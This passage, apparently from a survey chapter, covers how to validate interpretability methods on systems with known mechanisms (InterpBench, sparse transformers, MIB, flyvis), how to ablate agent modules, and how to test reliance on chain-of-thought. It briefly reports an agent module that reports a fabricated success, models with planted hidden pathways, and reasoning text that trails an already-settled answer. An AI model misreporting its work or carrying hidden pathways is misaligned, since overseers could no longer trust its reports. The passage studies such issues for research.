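No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game. Transistors make up general-purpose parts such as adders, and a game can still boot without a part that it doesn't use while booting. The lesion results were correct, because the chip can't boot Donkey Kong without those transistors. But it would be a mistake to infer what a part does from which behaviours fail without it, especially when only three were tested. The same caution applies to an attention head whose removal harms answers about capitals but not arithmetic. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip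 had repeated a single mathematical operation.

Recording activity without intervening was misleading too. Five transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, though none was directly related to that brightness. Another method, Granger causality, tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal. It correctly detected that the chip's registers affect its accumulator. But it also detected communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it did not detect the accumulator's effect on the registers. Researchers could tell the correct findings from the errors only because they knew the chip's design.

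### Circuits built into transformers

The most direct way to get a transformer with a known mechanism is to write the mechanism first. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a program into a transformer's weights, so every step and its location are known exactly. The compiled network looks little like a trained model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the weights and activations in Tracr networks are zero, and that none of their features are in superposition. A method tuned on such a network might rely on those zeros.

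Gupta and colleagues therefore train new transformers to carry out the compiled programs. They assign each step of a program to an attention head or MLP layer. During training, they use interchange interventions to swap that component's activation, and they penalise the network when its answer doesn't match the program's prediction.

An earlier version of the training method never swapped components without an assigned step, so those components could still affect the answer. Suppose a network should output 3x + 2, and one unit is assigned to compute this. The network could add the outputs of three units, which write 3x + 2, x and −x. For x = 1, it correctly outputs 5. Giving the first unit its value for x = 4 changes the answer to 14, as the program predicts. But doing the same to the second unit changes the answer to 8, even though that unit is supposed to have no role. InterpBench's stricter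 training also swaps the unassigned components and penalises any change in the answer.

InterpBench contains 86 of these models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the name circuit. Their weights resemble those of ordinary networks more than Tracr's do. They also responded more like ordinary networks when the researchers ran a circuit search on both and ablated everything the search had rejected.

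Even in these models, which components count as part of the circuit depends on the intervention. Only components inside the circuit affected the output under mean ablation, but some outside it also did under zero ablation. The training requires only that replacing an outside component's activations with those from another input has no effect, so these components can still add a constant, which zeroing removes.

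The researchers compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than three of the others. It did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, which estimates effects from gradients at several points between two inputs. An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found ACDC about as good as subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. On InterpBench, a randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74 per cent of the time.

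Edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to connections, did poorly. This may say more about the models than about the method. Both EAP and subnetwork probing rely on gradients, and the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they passed every swap in the validation data. (Some of the circuit misrankings that Geng and colleagues diagnosed also came from InterpBench.)

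### Models trained to be sparse

Researchers know the mechanism in networks with compiled or trained-in circuits, but each of these networks does only one small task. Another approach is to train a language model on ordinary text under restrictions that make its parts easier to identify. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, and found circuits compact enough to inspect. A zero weight means that a particular connection is absent, but researchers still have to test which of the remaining connections produce a behaviour.

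Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limit how many neurons can be active at once. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight with the highest activations stay on at any token. An MLP's output is always a sum of its active neurons' output vectors, so here the sum has at most eight terms. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders assume this form, so researchers can check whether those methods recover the right vectors.

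The neurons are also easier to describe than usual. For each of 100 neurons, a language model wrote a description from the passages that activated the neuron most, then used it to predict which of 20 other passages would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Ten of the 20 passages activated the neuron and ten did not. With so few inactive passages, this test will often miss a description that is too general, for the same reason that a small random sample missed most errors in the France example.

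Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of total and active features. For every true neuron, they found the learned feature whose output vector was most similar to the neuron's. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder still scored higher when they changed the number of active features or the way of selecting them.

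This score measures how well a method recovers true parts, but it doesn't account for false ones. A learned feature that matches no neuron doesn't lower the average, and one feature can be the closest match for several neurons. The test also favours transcoders to some extent, because a transcoder has nearly the same form as this model's MLP layers, which are sparser than ordinary ones.

To study a more typical layer, they trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron combined many unrelated sparse neurons, about 150 of which accounted for 80 per cent of what it responded to. Researchers therefore have an example of superposition in which they know roughly what was combined, though the imitation isn't exact.

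The sparse model's circuits aren't known in advance. When the researchers zeroed all but 11 neurons, the model kept 95 per cent of the probability it had given to "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". When they removed only those 11, it kept 20 per cent. Because they found this circuit with the usual faithfulness and completeness tests, it can't be used to measure those tests' errors. The same is true of the modular addition model, whose published mechanism also comes from experiments on the trained network.

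### A benchmark on trained language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compares methods mostly on ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. One track scores methods that find circuits. The other scores methods that locate a variable of a claimed algorithm, and also includes questions about the country, continent and language of cities.

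In the circuit track, each method ranks the model's components or connections. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked 0.1 per cent, then 0.2 per cent, and so on up to the whole model, and computes faithfulness at each size. One score, the circuit–model distance, is the average gap between faithfulness and 1. Equal ranges of circuit size get equal weight in this average, so circuits with more than a tenth of the connections account for nine tenths of the weight. A second score averages faithfulness itself and so rewards circuits that outperform the model. The circuit–model distance is more relevant to what the model relies on.

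Nobody knows the true circuits in these four models, so Mueller and colleagues added a small model in the style of InterpBench, with a known circuit for the name task. The table compares the AUROC on that model with the distance for the name task in GPT-2 small.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
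| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| EAP with patching from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |

Exact patching produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than a random ranking on the known circuit. EAP with mean ablation did badly in GPT-2 small but well on the known circuit. The two sets of results come from different networks, so they don't prove that choosing a method by faithfulness leads to the wrong choice. Mueller and colleagues also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests connections only one at a time. A single known circuit also gives a noisy estimate. The random rankings averaged 0.44 over three attempts, though chance should give 0.5, so the gap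 between 0.71 and 0.81 may not mean much.

EAP-IG with steps between inputs had the best average results across all tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later entries from three teams. One team averaged the rankings of several methods and got the highest faithfulness. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and its circuits generally came closest to the model's behaviour. None of the new entries has a score on the model with the known circuit, so their circuits may be more faithful without including more of the true connections.

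In the variable track, distributed alignment search performed best of the original methods, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. Arad and colleagues report two extensions that add non-linear functions to the search. On Llama-3.1, these raised the average interchange intervention accuracy for a city's continent from 75 per cent to 83 per cent with one extension and 84 per cent with the other. But Arad and colleagues say these results need further checks, because flexible maps can supply a variable that the model doesn't have.

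The claimed algorithms in this track are hypotheses. For two-digit addition, the methods have to find a variable that records whether to carry a one. In Gemma-2, every method scored about as well as chance. The methods may have missed the variable, but Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the model may not have one, so a low score here doesn't show that a method failed.

### Fifty copies with the same wiring

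A known wiring diagram also gives a partial answer to check the tests against. Biologists have mapped how neurons connect in the fruit fly's visual system, and a network called flyvis reproduces this map for 64 cell types. Its other 734 parameters are set by training the network to estimate motion in films. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested 50 trained copies of the network with identical wiring. The copies have 604 kinds of connection between cell types, few enough to remove each one separately.

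Dhawan did this in ten copies and used the results to judge attribution patching. The estimates were accurate only for the intervention they were designed for. Estimates designed for zeroing a connection had an average rank correlation of 0.126 with the measured effects of replacing its signal with an average from other films. Estimates designed for that replacement had a correlation of 0.872. Even with the better estimates, the 20 highest-ranked connections included only about 13 of the 20 with the largest measured effects.

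The choice of replacement could also create a false circuit. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that would preserve the network's response to moving patterns when all other connections were ablated. In one version, each ablated connection supplied its average signal over the same film. The search then succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so the others couldn't have carried the image through the network. The averages still contained information about the film, so the ablated connections were supplying the answer. When the ablated connections' signals were set to zero instead, the search found no working set of up to 60 connections. Adding connections in order of their measured effects took a median of 320 to reach a working set.

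The circuit also depended on which copy Dhawan examined. A search for cell types that preserve the responses of the fly's motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5, succeeded in 25 copies and failed in 25. With T4 and T5 silenced, 40 copies could judge the motion in at most two of eight clips, but two copies could still judge it in six. The silencing also removed eight of the 34 cell types that feed the output, so some of the damage may come directly from losing those inputs.

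In six of the first ten copies, adding four to nine whole cell types to a fixed core was enough to pass the test. These types added 71 to 164 connections, of which only 13 to 31 were necessary. Describing the circuit by cell type would therefore include many connections that the behaviour, as tested, doesn't need. The pass mark was also lenient because it set no limits on response strength. When Dhawan required each response to be between half and twice its normal strength, only two of the six sets of cell types passed.

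Flyvis has known wiring, but nobody knows in advance how it detects motion. Removing each connection separately reliably measures its individual effect, and these measurements are a fair standard for testing a method that estimates those effects. They don't show how the connections work together, so they can't establish whether a proposed circuit is the true mechanism.

### From small models to large ones

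Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a worst-case test, because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model is unlikely to find it in a large one. This reasoning is reasonable when a method fails because of a general weakness, but less convincing for EAP, which may have failed because the gradients were unusually small.

Success is harder to extrapolate to large language models. Each InterpBench model performs one task, while a large language model performs thousands with the same components. The training also discourages self-repair, because the network is penalized if a backup takes over for a swapped component and the answer doesn't change as the program predicts. A test could therefore do well on these models and still miss redundant parts of a language model.

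The same error rates can also make the reported circuit less accurate in a larger network. The test in the opening example found 80 per cent of the true connections and accepted 2.1 per cent of the others. In a model with 100,000 connections, 500 of them in the circuit, these rates would give 400 true connections and about 2,100 false ones. So 16 per cent of the reported connections would be correct, compared with 67 per cent in the small network.

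The small number of known systems also limits how precisely a test's error rate can be estimated. A test that accepted no false circuit in 16 models could still have a true error rate as high as 17 per cent (the upper 95 per cent bound), even for models of the same kind.

The specific mistakes found by trying tests on known systems carry over to large models better than the measured rates do. An investigator working on a large model can check whether the replacement values leak the answer, as they did in flyvis, and whether the claimed circuit contains a path from input to output. Planting a known mechanism in the large model gives a more realistic estimate of the rates, because the surrounding network is real. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their detection rates apply to the kinds of pathway they planted, and a mechanism that arises in ordinary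 training may be harder to find.

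## Testing the named modules of agents and other composite systems

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with other software, which lets it use tools, keep notes and take many steps towards a goal. Designers often add named modules, such as a memory, a planner or a critic that reviews drafts. These modules are easier to test than attention heads because the code marks where each one begins and ends, and each module's name suggests what it should do. But a module may not do what its name suggests, and the rest of the agent may never use its output.

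### Modules that run without effect

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, audited an open-source agent whose documentation claims 25 mechanisms borrowed from cognitive science. Their preprint describes several ways in which a module can run and still change nothing:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The module discards its result | A "nine-state controller" computes how to move between states, then outputs a value that doesn't depend on this |
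| The inputs are constant | An "intuition engine" always receives the message that its last action succeeded, so its confidence climbs to 1.0 |
| The output ignores the input | A "global workspace" gives the same consciousness score, 0.3867, for 200 different contents |
| Nothing reads the output | A 15-stage pipeline ends in a call to the language model that uses none of the seven results computed along the way |

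A tool that records which code runs would list all of these modules as active, but an agent can succeed at its tasks even when they contribute nothing.

A module can also affect an agent even when nothing reads its output. The audited agent's "holographic memory" resets the random number generator that the whole program shares, and in one test this shifted a value used elsewhere from 0.32 to 0.54. An investigator who switched the memory off might see the agent behave differently and wrongly conclude that it uses its memories. Leaving the module running and replacing only its output is therefore a better test.

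### From a module's output to a decision

The test takes five steps:

1. State which decision the module should influence, and how. A planner, for example, should change the order of the agent's actions.
2. Trace the module's output through the code to that decision. A log entry doesn't count unless it can change what the agent does.
3. Replace the output with a constant, and in a separate condition with the module's output from another task.
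4. Run each version many times on the same tasks. Choose the measure, the number of runs and the statistical test in advance.
5. Repeat the comparison with other modules replaced as well.

Repeated runs are necessary because agents usually involve some randomness. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks with its planner and 54 with the planner's output held constant. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance. The investigator would need about 1,060 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

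Starting both versions from the same saved point can reduce this number. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) copied each run just after the agent's working context had been replaced, when the agent had to rely on its saved notes. It left the notes intact in one copy, blanked them in another, and replaced them in a third with notes of the same length from a different task. Average success fell by 14.1 points with blank notes and 11.5 with the wrong ones, so the agents were using what the notes contained.

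Removing an agent's memory doesn't by itself show that the agent uses the memory's content. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store experience from earlier tasks. One web-browsing agent stored only short summaries, and removing them lowered its success on all four kinds of task. Replacing the summaries with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols, however, made little difference. The agent seems to have benefited from having some text there, regardless of its content. But agents that stored full records of earlier successes did much worse on most tasks when the records were irrelevant.

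Irrelevant text can therefore serve as a placebo. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) examines how stored facts about a user affect which news outlets a model cites, and uses a memory about houseplants as a control. Across six models, the houseplant memory had no detectable effect on any of five outcomes. Two individual models showed a change, with p-values of about 0.02, but one or two of the 30 comparisons (six models times five outcomes) should fall below 0.05 by chance.

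Pooling can also hide a real effect. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play investors with different personas, and compared repeating each persona's instructions at every step with repeating a legal notice. The instructions moved different personas in opposite directions, so the pooled comparison showed no significant difference (p = 0.72). Investigators who expect this should plan a comparison for each persona in advance, because a comparison chosen after the pooled test finds no effect is weaker evidence.

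A shuffled control may leave part of the real signal in place. The agents in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) remember which other agents were worth asking. After the experimenters shuffled these memories, 47 of the 144 records about agents with evidence were still assigned to an agent with evidence. The control may therefore underestimate how much the agents depend on correct records. The result also depends on whether the investigator measures whom the agents consult or how good their answers are, since the memory changed the first but didn't detectably improve the second.

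The evidence is stronger when a replacement produces a specific predicted change, as in an interchange intervention. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents in a simulated world that starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers of five. One agent had written in its memory files that throwing a rock hard enough produces more blocks, and it built six towers on average. When the experimenters erased every mention of this from the files, it built two, the most the original blocks allow. Its scores on three other goals didn't change, although five runs per version could detect only large differences.

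*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) applies the same idea to robots. Any disturbance might alter a robot's next movement, so the experimenters gave the robot the stored history of an episode with the opposite target. Its later behaviour shifted towards that wrong target.

### The audit of 25 modules

Chen and colleagues traced the output of all 25 modules in their agent. Language models with read-only access to the code answered four questions about each module: what it computes, what kind of computation this is, whether the result reaches any output, and what side effects it has. Every answer cited line numbers.

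None of the 25 modules changed which steps the program took. For 18 of them, the computed value never reached an output. Four added only cosmetic details, such as a prefix on a piece of text. The remaining three did some real work, but the program discarded the results, never read them or reported a fabricated success.

Chen and colleagues then tested 11 of these modules, plus one from a second system, against 61 predictions written down beforehand. They confirmed 53, partly confirmed two and found five false, and the last was ambiguously worded. The 53 successes are less impressive than they look because, as they acknowledge, reading the code had already revealed most of the answers. They also revised the plan for the nine-state controller twice after seeing pilot data.

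Many of the experiments tested individual modules. For example, the "causal reasoning" module got the direction of cause and effect right in half of a set of artificial cases, which is no better than guessing. The main results don't compare the whole agent's success with and without each module.

The failures fall into five classes:

| Class | Example | Prospect of repair |
|---|---|---|
| A real algorithm with a broken connection | A planner that stops searching too early | Good |
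| A faulty algorithm | A "dopamine system" whose reward estimates grow without limit | Moderate |
| The defining operation is missing | An "active inference" module that never minimises anything | Needs a new implementation |
| A hidden side effect | The memory that resets the random number generator | Isolate the generator |
| Never called, or given constants | A "thalamic filter" that connects to four modules and calls none | Mixed |

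Chen and colleagues tried repairs only for the first two classes, so the prospects for repairing the others are predictions. The planner solved one of its 36 test tasks before any repairs, 23 after four fixes and all 36 after a fifth. Reconnecting the nine-state controller cut its error by 52 per cent, but this was a single training run on a task chosen to suit it. Neither result shows that the whole agent would do better.

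The module from the second system worked by itself but failed in the running program. It computes phi, which integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, uses to measure how far a system's parts act as a whole. The program includes a check that compares the result with shuffled data. When the researchers ran this check separately, it correctly gave random noise a score of 0 and strongly coupled signals scores of 0.84 to 0.91. In the running program, at least on the hardware they used, a missing entry in a lookup table prevented the check from running, and the program classed noise as integrated.

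The audit can't show how common such failures are, because it covers one unnamed system and a single module of another. Nine of the 18 modules whose values never reached an output had no experimental test. The verdicts on those nine rest on language models' reading of the code, and the researchers didn't measure how reliable that reading was.

### A census of 59 systems

*The Testability Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a second preprint by the same team, surveyed the 59 most-starred Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that describe themselves as cognitive architectures. The team checked whether the code files named in each project's main documentation exist. Thirteen projects (22 per cent) named no code files. In 21 projects (36 per cent) every named file existed, and in 25 (42 per cent) at least one was missing. The median project in this last group lacked 8 per cent of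 its named files, and the worst lacked 79.5 per cent.

Of the 186 missing files, 159 had never existed in their project's visible history, which suggests that most weren't deleted files left in outdated documentation. One project accounts for 66 of the 159, but the pattern doesn't depend on it, because in 18 of the 25 projects none of the missing files had ever existed. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers mostly describe modules they never built. A missing file could also be an example script or a misspelt path, so the count doesn't show how many mechanisms are missing.

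Before downloading anything, the team predicted that at least half of the projects would have missing files. The prediction fails if the 13 projects that name no files are counted as having none missing (25 of 59, or 42 per cent), but succeeds if they are left out (25 of 46, or 54 per cent). The team chose the first method before scoring the results and reports both. They also predicted that projects using more cognitive vocabulary would have more missing files, but found almost no correlation (−0.10).

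Only one of the 59 projects included tests that could disprove its claims. The census didn't include running any of the code, so it doesn't show how many of the existing modules have an effect.

### Agents built for ablation

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, instead built small agents with modules designed to be removed. The agents move around a grid, and they learned their tasks by imitating a program that solves them. Some have a workspace, which is a set of memory slots that the rest of the agent can read. Some also have a self-model, which summarises the agent's internal state and supplies its confidence in each decision. Phua states that the agents are not conscious and uses them only to test what such mechanisms do.

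Across 20 separately trained agents, removing the self-model hardly changed average accuracy (88.5 per cent before and 88.2 after). But the AUROC, which measured how well confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones, fell from 0.92 to 0.50, the level expected by chance. Replacing the self-model's output with noise or shuffled values had the same effect, so the content of the output mattered. In another task, which required remembering two cues, agents reported both correctly in 99.5 per cent of episodes with four workspace slots, 28.1 per cent with two and none with zero.

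The complete failures follow from the design. The part that reports confidence reads only the self-model, so removing the self-model leaves confidence nearly constant and unable to distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones. Similarly, the cues reach the rest of the agent only through the workspace, so removing the workspace cuts them off. These experiments confirm that the modules do their jobs in these agents, unlike most of the modules in the audit, but they don't show that a different system would need such modules.

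In a third experiment, noise equal to 4 per cent of the signal in the workspace lowered the accuracy of agents without a self-model to 75 per cent. Agents trained with a self-model stayed above 80 per cent accuracy even with noise at 50 per cent. This advantage remained when Phua bypassed the self-model, so something else about those agents' design or training may be responsible.

### Testing modules together

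Modules can make up for one another, as attention heads do. In *RecMem* (2026), removing an agent's memory of past episodes lowered its score only from 81.10 to 79.94, partly because a second memory had stored some of the same details.

An investigator can test every combination of modules when there are only a few. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components, most of them instructions in the model's prompt. On questions that require facts from several documents, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten repeats.

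Liu summarises each component's contribution by its Shapley value:

Shapley value of a component = average gain in score when it is added, over all orders of adding the components

Suppose an agent scores 0.10 without modules A and B, 0.30 with only A, 0.20 with only B, and 0.30 with both. A raises the score by 0.20 if it is added first and by 0.10 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 0.15. B raises the score by 0.10 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its value is 0.05. The two values add up to the total gain of 0.20.

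| Component | Multi-document questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

These averages hide differences between settings. Adding reflection to tools lowered the score on multi-document questions by 0.072 in the 8-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.072 in a 70-billion-parameter model, though each figure comes from a single run.

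Liu also reports that in every setting some smaller combination matched or beat the full set. The best of many noisy scores is likely to do so by chance. Tools alone scored 0.284 in the run where they first ranked best, but averaged only 0.233 over ten repeats.

### The written chain of thought as a component

A reasoning model writes out steps before it answers. This text, its chain of thought, resembles a module because the model reads it back while producing the answer. An experimenter can therefore test it by editing the text:

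| Edit | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | Whether the later steps are needed |
| Insert an error | Whether the answer depends on what the steps say |
| Paraphrase the steps | Whether the exact wording matters as well as the meaning |

For the last of these, *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) has another model paraphrase the first half of the reasoning, and the tested model then continues from the new text.

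Models often need only part of their reasoning. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), nearly half of the originally correct answers stayed correct when the experimenters kept only the first quarter of the reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point where the answer becomes fixed. Corrupting the text before this point did much more damage than corrupting the text after it, even though the later text often included steps where the model appeared to recheck its answer.

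The harder the question, the more the model's answer depends on the steps it writes out. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token. If those are enough to answer the question, the written steps are redundant. If not, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) gives an example with questions about nested sentences. Thinking raised Claude's accuracy only from 99.2 to 100 per cent on easy questions about the simplest plausible sentences, but from 18.0 to 58.8 per cent on hard questions about much more complex ones. A model that ignored a corrupted chain of thought and answered directly would therefore lose less than one percentage point on the easy questions and about 41 on the hard ones, and a model that followed the errors could lose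 more.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy exam questions that mainly require recall, probes could decode the final answer from the activations long before it appeared in the text. Stopping the model once a probe indicated that it had settled on an answer reduced the number of tokens by up to 80 per cent on these questions, with similar accuracy, and by up to 30 per cent on difficult science questions.

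In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models given altered reasoning usually still answered easy questions correctly, but on hard ones they followed the reasoning even when it was wrong. Across 28,584 continuations, how hard the question was for the model accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation that the statistical analysis could explain, and the type of alteration for 0.8 per cent. Because these figures cover only the explained variation, they don't mean that difficulty predicts almost every answer. Extra training in reasoning weakened the difference between easy and hard questions in one model.

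The measure of difficulty has to be independent of the edits. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a question's difficulty for a model as the length of the shortest part of the model's reasoning that is enough for a correct answer. This is useful for finding wasted steps, but it can't be used to show that harder questions need more reasoning, because they do by definition. The model's accuracy without any reasoning would be a better measure for that.

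Tests that insert errors can also overstate how much a model relies on the steps of a solution if the solution states the answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems, each ending with a line that stated the answer. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points, which shows that the model had mostly been copying the stated answer.

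Garcia also combined correct reasoning steps with a wrong final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63 to 100 per cent of cases, while one with 32 billion did so in about 1 per cent. As controls, Garcia recommends testing the question without any reasoning, recording where the text states the answer, and corrupting each part of the reasoning in turn.

A correct answer after corrupted reasoning doesn't prove that the model ignored the text, either. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) removed the question and left only the corrupted reasoning. Models, especially larger ones, could still give the correct answer, so they must have used the text and corrected its errors.
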